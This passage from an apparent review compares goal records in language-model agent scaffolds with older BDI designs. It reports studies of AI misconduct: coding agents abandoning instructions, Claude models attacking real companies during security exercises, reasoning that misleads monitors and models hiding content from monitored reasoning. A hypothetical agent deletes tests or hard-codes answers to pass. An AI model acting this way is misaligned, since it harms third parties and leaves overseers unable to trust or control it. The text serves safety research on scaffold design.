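Dispositions from training are easiest to see when they oppose the instruction. In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents an instruction that favoured one value over another, for example speed over security. The agents did 12 programming jobs in a small codebase. In half the experiments, the code contained comments with arguments against the instruction. The researchers also swapped the two values to see whether the agents resisted both instructions equally. They ran each version ten times.

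In one test, the agent's instruction was to save time by relying on an earlier login check instead of checking again before sensitive operations. When the comments favoured security, GPT-5 mini obeyed at first, but by the ninth job it was breaking the instruction in every run. When the instruction favoured security and the comments favoured speed, GPT-5 mini drifted little. Both GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 also abandoned an instruction to export users' data without anonymising it once the comments raised privacy concerns. By contrast, Grok Code Fast 1 sometimes gave up privacy when the comments favoured more useful data.

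The agents' choices weren't necessarily bad. Some of the comments claimed to come from security reviewers or to report warnings from the legal department, and a careful human programmer might also have stopped following the original instruction. But the results show that the slot was incomplete, because someone who read only the instruction would have predicted the opposite of what GPT-5 mini was doing by the ninth job. The comments still mattered a great deal. Without them, Haiku 4.5 almost never broke an instruction, and some of the other models' violations looked like mistakes.

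### Four break-ins during security tests

In 2026, Anthropic found four incidents in which its Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems during security exercises. In each exercise, the model's task was to break into a fictional target and retrieve a piece of secret information. The prompts stated that the model had no internet access, but a misconfigured environment gave it access. None of the prompts specified which systems the model could attack.

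Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package to PyPI, the public library from which most Python programmers install code. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and one leaked credentials that the model used to enter a real security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with almost the same name as its fictional target. An unreleased research model broke into neighbouring machines after its own target shut down, and stopped when it recognised a real company. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable and tried to abandon the task, but the command for doing so didn't work, and it eventually attacked a third party.

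Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) found no sign that the models had goals beyond the exercise. The models kept trying to do what the prompt asked. To find out what would have stopped them, the researchers edited the transcripts of three incidents and reran the models from where each edit was made.

| Model | Edit | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Added technical signs that the internet was real | It wrote that the target might be real in 88% of replays instead of 11%, but went ahead in about 45% either way. |
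| Mythos 5 | Added a line stating outright that the host was on the public internet | It never used that route to upload the package, but in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated alternative. |
| Mythos 5 | Added a reminder to touch only systems named in the task | It stopped in 90% of replays if the reminder came last, and in 40% if it came three turns earlier. |
| Opus 4.7 | Added a record showing that the company had existed for years | It acted against the target in 67% of replays, compared with 69% before. |
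| Opus 4.7 | Added a notice on the company's system that access was not permitted | It acted in 23%, nearly always just reading data. |
| Opus 4.7 | Added an operator's message prohibiting access | It stopped in every replay. |
| Research model | Offered a way to end an impossible task without penalty | It gave up in every replay within four turns of losing its target. |

The simplest explanation is that the prompts were badly written. They gave the models a goal and a false statement about the internet, and set no limits on where the models could look. On this view, the goal slot governed the behaviour too strongly. The effect of the operator's message and the research model's readiness to stop both support this explanation.

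But the models could recognise the missing limits. At one point Mythos 5 wrote that uploading to the real PyPI would be a real attack and not acceptable, then concluded that it was probably in a simulation. When the researchers showed separate copies of the model each piece of evidence on its own, the copies judged 79 per cent of it to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly labelled evidence that way in only 1 per cent of its actions. The cause seems to be a tendency to keep going more than ignorance. The fading effect of the reminder also suggests this, since a person reading the prompt would have found the reminder just as clear after three turns.

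These replays started in the middle of an attack, so they may underestimate how well a limit would have worked in the original prompt. In simulated versions of the exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82 per cent of runs, compared with 31 per cent for the newer Claude Opus 5 and 33 per cent for the newer Claude Mythos 5.1. The two newer models took these actions only after writing, correctly, that the environment was simulated, so we can't tell from these rates how often they would attack a real system.

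### Can the agent's reasoning fill the gap?

The reasoning that many models write before they act could reveal any motives missing from the goal slot, but Anthropic's experience suggests caution in relying on it. Anthropic's first account of the incidents, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), attributed the attacks to a belief that the targets were simulated, because the models had often written this. The company later said that it should not have based such strong claims on the models' own statements.

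Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini had suggested that a second model could check an agent's plans, and Anthropic tried one such check on the Mythos 5 transcript. The monitoring model flagged about 50 per cent of the actions when it couldn't read Mythos 5's reasoning, but only about 1 per cent when it could. The reasoning's claim that everything was simulated had apparently misled the monitor as well. Other monitors, which Anthropic had built to block attempts to escape a test environment, reliably caught the behaviour.

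Controlled experiments have measured how often written reasoning mentions a known influence. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) gave 12 models with publicly available weights 498 multiple-choice questions and added hints, such as a user's opinion about the answer. When a hint changed a model's answer, Young checked whether the reasoning acknowledged the hint. Across 41,832 runs, the acknowledgement rate ranged from 39.7 to 89.9 per cent, depending on the model. Earlier work had found rates as low as 25 per cent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39 per cent for DeepSeek-R1.

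Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini knew of an early result of this kind but weren't very worried, partly because GPT-4 had not shown the effect when they tried it and partly because a language agent's designers would not put biased hints in its prompt. Young's results suggest that the effect still occurs, and an agent can pick up biased hints from emails and code comments while it works, even if its designers put none in its prompt.

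Written reasoning is still worth reading. The model that mentioned the hint least often in Young's test still did so in about two-fifths of the cases where the hint mattered. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) recommends monitoring written reasoning alongside other safety methods but warns that its usefulness may be fragile. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) predicts that models will become harder to monitor this way as they become more capable, because they can do more without writing anything down and have more control over what they write.

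The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reached a similar conclusion in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技, describes two of the findings. Without writing out any working, GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, compared with a limit of about 6 minutes for earlier models. Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when researchers told them to, though they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. AISI did not report how often models do this in ordinary use.

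A BDI agent can't carry out a plan that isn't on its intention stack, but GPT-6 Astra's results suggest that a language model could work out a somewhat complex plan without leaving any trace in the agent's goal slot, memory or log.

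## Which features of the older designs should language-model scaffolds adopt?

Scaffolds would benefit most from the older features that ordinary code can enforce, because a language model may not follow a rule it is given. Some experimental evidence supports recording an agent's commitments and using a fixed rule to handle changes to them. The case for the other features so far rests mostly on argument.

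In *Architectures for Building Agentic AI*, Nowaczyk (2025) proposes carrying BDI ideas over by letting the language model suggest beliefs and draft plans, while the code around it decides which of them the agent adopts, keeps and drops. In the running example, an agent looks after a fleet of electric vehicles. When a battery overheats, the model proposes a diagnosis and a response, such as limiting the vehicle's power. The code checks the proposal against known hazards, tries it in a simulation and allows only reversible commands within set limits. If any check fails, the agent does nothing to the vehicle and alerts a person. The design is sensible, but Nowaczyk argues for it without testing it.

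### Knowing when to stop

A success condition lets the scaffold recognise that a goal is finished, and a drop condition lets it give up, as in the BDI construct Goal(*s*, *P*, *f*). *Agentifying Agentic AI* (Dignum and Dignum, 2025) gives the example of an agent booking a flight from Amsterdam to Paris. If the goal record limits the search to routes in roughly the right direction, the agent can stop once it has tried them all. Without that limit, it might book a flight via Rome.

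Coding agents seem slow to abandon tasks they can't complete. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), three models attempted 642 programming tasks under three scaffolds. The median failed run produced 1.6 to 2.0 times as much text as the median successful run with the same model and scaffold. A spending limit would end failing runs sooner, but it would also cut off some slow runs that were about to succeed. Nowaczyk recommends such limits, along with a logged code for why the agent stopped. A reader could then see whether a goal disappeared because the agent achieved it or because the agent reached its spending limit. A BDI agent's goal list often didn't show why a goal had disappeared.

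Some evidence also supports checking the result at the end. In the same 642 tasks, agents that ran tests after their last edit had roughly twice the odds of success, with scaffold, programming language and length of run held constant. Testing may not explain the whole difference, because an agent is more likely to reach a final test when its work is going well.

### Checking a goal before adopting it

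Before adopting a goal, a scaffold should check that somebody wants it and that the agent can achieve it. *Prospective Memory for Proactive LLM Agents* (2026) describes an assistant that stores an intention for later only when an explicit instruction or a well-supported user need justifies it, and links each stored intention to the observations behind it. Available tools don't count as evidence of what the user wants, so an assistant shouldn't infer that its user wants a table just because it can book restaurants.

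*Empty Commitments* (2026) deals with promises that an agent's setup doesn't allow it to keep. For instance, an assistant with no timer and no lasting memory shouldn't agree to remind someone about a meeting on Friday. If the goal record listed the tools a goal requires, code could compare that list with the tools the agent has and refuse the goal if any were missing.

Goals the model creates for itself also need a check. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) asks which constraints a subgoal should inherit from the goal above it. If the original goal forbids spending money, its subgoals presumably should too, and the scaffold can copy the restriction to them automatically.

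The evidence is thinnest for this feature, because none of these proposals comes with a measurement of what an adoption check achieves by itself.

### A record of current commitments

*Commitment Hierarchies under Intent Revision* (Chowdhury, 2026) provides the best evidence for a commitment record. In one experiment with 120 GPT-5 runs, the requirements changed partway through a task. Agents that kept their completed work and their full message history passed 11 per cent of the time, no better than agents that started again. When agents kept the work but had their history replaced with a statement of what was done and what remained, they passed 52 per cent of the time.

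This is a large improvement, but the record may not explain all of it. The replacement also removed many messages about the old requirements, which may have helped by itself, since the trading experiments on goal drift suggest that agents tend to copy the pattern of their earlier behaviour.

*Use and Disuse* (Zeng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a scaffold called Hippocam, built around a stack of "intents". Each intent has a purpose and conditions for success and failure. When one ends, a language model summarises the work on it, keeping what the remaining intents need. With the same DeepSeek model used throughout, Hippocam completed 97.8 per cent of household tasks in a text-based simulation, while a plain agent completed 78.4 per cent.

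Other results make it harder to credit the stack. ACE, a rival that keeps a playbook of lessons from past tasks, also scored 97.8 per cent. HiAgent, which organises its work by subgoals, did better than the plain agent on the household tasks but worse on simulated science experiments, where it scored 56.7 per cent against the plain agent's 66.9.

In a more precise test, Zeng and colleagues left the stack in place but stopped the summariser from using it to decide what to keep. The score fell from 85.1 to 77.8 per cent when the agent did one task at a time, and from 88.7 to 65.6 per cent when it had to switch between tasks. Using the current goals to decide what to keep therefore helped the agent retain the right information, especially when it had several tasks. The test doesn't show whether the success and failure conditions helped. A language model, rather than code, judges whether Hippocam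 has met those conditions.

Wherever possible, code should also fill in the record's "done" column from the action log, because a language model's entries about itself can be wrong. *Empty Commitments* cites studies in which agents broke procedures they had agreed to follow, claimed to have finished work they hadn't, and wrote reports that differed from their own action logs. An entry on a BDI intention stack is reliable because the interpreter will run it, but a language model may not do what it writes down.

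### Deciding what survives a change of mind

Suppose an agent looking for a hotel has run a search, filtered the results by location and then filtered them by rating. In Chowdhury's example, the user might now say one of three things:

- "Also check the reviews." All the work so far remains valid, and the agent adds a step.
- "Never mind the fancy options." The agent drops the rating filter and goes back to the longer list.
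- "I'd rather be near the airport." The location filter is out of date, and so is everything after it.

A model that reviews each step separately can go wrong in the last case. Because the rating requirement hasn't changed, it may keep the list of highly rated hotels, even though they are all in the wrong part of town. Chowdhury proves that any fixed rule based only on a step's own requirement, and not on what has happened to the steps before it, must in some cases either reuse an outdated result or redo valid work.

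Chowdhury's solution is to ask the model only to classify the change and let code work out the consequences. The code has a record of which steps depend on which requirements and on one another, so it can mark the affected steps and redo only those.

Given the right classification, this rule produced a correct result in all 1,080 travel-planning cases and cost 43 per cent less than starting again. In a harder version with reworded requests, GPT-4o supplied the classification, and the method still achieved 90 per cent of the possible savings without reusing anything outdated. When GPT-4o instead judged each step separately, it achieved 44 per cent of the possible savings. But the advantage depends on the task. In another set of tests, judging each step separately achieved 98.5 per cent of the savings, with one wrong answer in 150 cases.

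These results are good evidence for dividing the work this way, but the conditions were favourable. Chowdhury used templates and paraphrases instead of real users' requests, and the code had a complete record of dependencies. The method also can't take back an email that the agent has already sent. Nor does it determine how often an agent should reconsider, which the Tileworld experiments tested, because Chowdhury's rule applies only after somebody has announced a change.

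### Rules outside the model

*Credo* (Lu, Crotty and Çetintemel, 2026) describes a design that keeps beliefs and rules in a database and uses them to control a series of language-model steps. Its example system answers financial questions, such as how much Apple's revenue changed in a year. Each belief has a value and a confidence score. One belief estimates how complex the question is, and another records whether the retrieved documents contain the answer.

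Developers then write policies, which resemble BDI plans with context conditions. One policy switches to the largest available model if the complexity is at least 0.25 and the confidence is high enough. Another changes the sequence of steps if the documents don't support an answer. Developers can also give each policy a priority, so the order is explicit when several apply.

Credo makes decisions such as the change of model easy to look up, but it has two limits as a template for goal records. First, its policies determine how the system carries out a task, not what it is trying to achieve. Second, a language model produces some of the beliefs, including the one about the documents, so the code may apply a policy correctly to a false belief. Lu and colleagues motivate Credo with accuracy figures from 18 fixed pipelines that did not use it. Changing only the search method raised one pipeline's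 accuracy from 43 to 64 per cent, which is evidence that such choices matter but not that Credo makes them well.

A result in *Harness Engineering* (2026) gives some support to using code over written instructions. Lin and colleagues had a program improve a coding scaffold, then measured how each part changed the success rate. Tools added 3.3 percentage points, extra code between the model and its tools added 2.2, and long-term memory added 5.6. The new system prompt alone lowered the rate by 2.3 points. These figures measure solved tasks, not obedience to rules. Chen's experiments on summarised prompts are more relevant to rules, because summarising a prompt cannot remove a check that runs in code.

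### A goal record for a coding agent

Suppose an online shop charges some customers twice, and its owner asks a coding agent to fix this. The record below has the features described so far, plus a list of permitted actions, which *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) includes in its definition of an intention.

```
Goal:               a customer who clicks "Pay" twice is charged once
Requested by:       the shop's owner, in issue 418
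Adoption check:     the agent can reproduce the bug and edit the
                    payment code; no other goal affects that code
Success condition:  the test command reports no failures
Drop condition:     the owner closes the issue, or three hours pass
Commitments:        done: reproduce the bug
                    now:  edit payments/charge.py
                    next: run the tests; send the change for review
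Reconsider if:      the owner edits the issue
Permitted actions:  read any file; edit files in payments/;
                    run the tests
```

The project has 212 tests. After the agent's first repair, three of them fail, and after two more attempts, one still fails. The agent then deletes the test folder and runs the test command again. With no tests to run, the command reports no failures, so the scaffold marks the goal as achieved.

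| Field | Does it catch the deletion? |
|---|---|
| Goal | No. The sentence is right, but nothing compares the shop's behaviour with it. |
| Adoption check | No. It ran before the work began. |
| Success condition | No. An empty set of tests has no failures. |
| Drop condition | No. The issue is open and there is time left. |
| Commitments | Only if code writes the entries from the log and somebody reads them. The model could truthfully write "no failures". |
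| Reconsideration rule | No. Deleting tests isn't one of the listed events. |
| Permitted actions | Yes, if code enforces the list. |

A list of permitted actions that appears only in the prompt makes deleting the folder a clear violation but doesn't prevent it. A check inside the scaffold's file editor isn't enough either, because the agent may be able to delete the folder with a shell command. The owner needs to make the folder read-only for every program the agent can run.

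Rewriting the success condition would also work. It could require all 212 original tests to pass in a copy that the agent can't change. Then the deletion would achieve nothing, even if the file permissions were wrong.

Neither repair catches a subtler trick, in which the agent adds a line to `payments/charge.py` that recognises the card number in the failing test and returns the expected answer. The agent has permission to edit that file, and all 212 tests would pass, but the shop would still charge real customers twice. The owner could discover this by reading the change or by running tests the agent has never seen.

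If the last test fails because the test itself is wrong, the agent should correct it, but it can't if the record makes the tests read-only. The agent therefore also needs a way to stop and ask, like the penalty-free exit that worked in Anthropic's replays.

### Do engineers still need beliefs and goals?

Ricci, Mariani and colleagues (2024), in *The Cognitive Hourglass*, argue that builders of language-model agents are wrong to discard concepts such as belief, goal and plan. They call this "eliminativism", the view that a higher-level description becomes unnecessary once a lower-level one exists. They point out that chemical bonds must have an explanation in physics, but no chemist would give up the laws of bonding and use only physics.

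Ricci and colleagues' practical concern is that people think about agents in terms of goals and reasons but have to control them with prompts and examples. This makes it harder to build large systems from simple parts and to understand the result. They propose a standard layer between people and models, much as the Internet Protocol connects many applications to many kinds of network. Goals, plans, constraints, explanations and facts would pass through it. They leave open how to build the layer.

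Agiollo and Omicini agree that the trend harms the engineering of intelligent systems, but they concede that doing without the older concepts may be quicker, and may do no harm in simple systems with few agents. Many current scaffolds fit that description.

Botti (2025), in *Agentic AI and Multiagentic*, complains that "agentic AI" is largely a new name for what researchers have studied for decades. He wants developers to use the established terms, build on existing work on communication and coordination, and treat language models as one of the techniques inside an agent. Reusing old work can save effort, but an idea's age isn't evidence that it improves a modern scaffold.

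Dignum and Dignum argue that a bad action can be worse than no action, because other agents may build on it before anyone notices. For example, an agent that can't get an appointment with the right person might make one with somebody else who is free. They would therefore start with a traditional agent and let a language model handle the details of complex actions, while the agent checks that the outcome is the expected one. The check would catch the wrong appointment if the expected outcome names the person.

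The opposing view is that structure should come from inside the model. *Critique of Agent Model* (2026) calls a system "agentic" if its competence comes from workflows that engineers built around it, and "agentive" if its goals, identity, decision-making, self-regulation and learning arise within the system. It attributes genuine agency only to agentive systems. Mingkai Deng, who submitted the paper to Hugging Face, wrote there that "better agents don't come from better harnesses" (a harness is a scaffold).

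Even if this is right about agency, it doesn't follow that scaffolds should stop keeping a goal record. The shop's owner wants customers charged only once, whether or not the program that fixes the bug is an agent in the full sense. Moving goals inside the model would also make them harder to read, which is a serious problem for anyone who has to supervise the model.

### Plain and structured scaffolds compared

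The claim that better models need less structure has good support in programming. According to *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 52.8 per cent of the problems in a standard benchmark with a minimal scaffold and 63.2 per cent with a fuller one, although the two runs may have differed in other ways. *Harness Engineering* reports that a later model solved about 74 per cent of the same benchmark with the minimal scaffold.

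In more recent comparisons, the choice of scaffold affects how many tokens (pieces of text) a model uses much more than how often it succeeds. Vats and Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, found that tokens used per solved task could differ by a factor of 40 between scaffolds. Success rates differed by at most 8 percentage points, and only the largest gap was statistically distinguishable from zero. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) tested four models on 58 series of programming requests. None of three fuller scaffolds gave any model a higher success rate than a minimal one did.

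These studies compare whole scaffolds, which differ mainly in their tools and in how they manage the model's context. Few comparisons change only how an agent stores its goals, and the experiments by Chowdhury and by Zeng and colleagues come closest. The programming results are therefore evidence against adding structure to make a strong model solve more tasks. They provide little evidence on whether a goal record helps a person predict or stop the agent, because a success rate doesn't measure either.

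The history of plan libraries also supports critics of added structure. Bădică and colleagues warn against forgetting the older research, but they accept that hand-built knowledge systems were brittle. A scaffold that forces every repair through the same fixed steps could be brittle in the same way.

Most of that brittleness came from plans, which told the agent how to do its work. A success condition and a list of permitted actions leave the method to the model. Either can still be wrong, as the faulty test in the shop's project shows, but the owner can correct it by editing one line of the record, without foreseeing how the agent will fix the bug.
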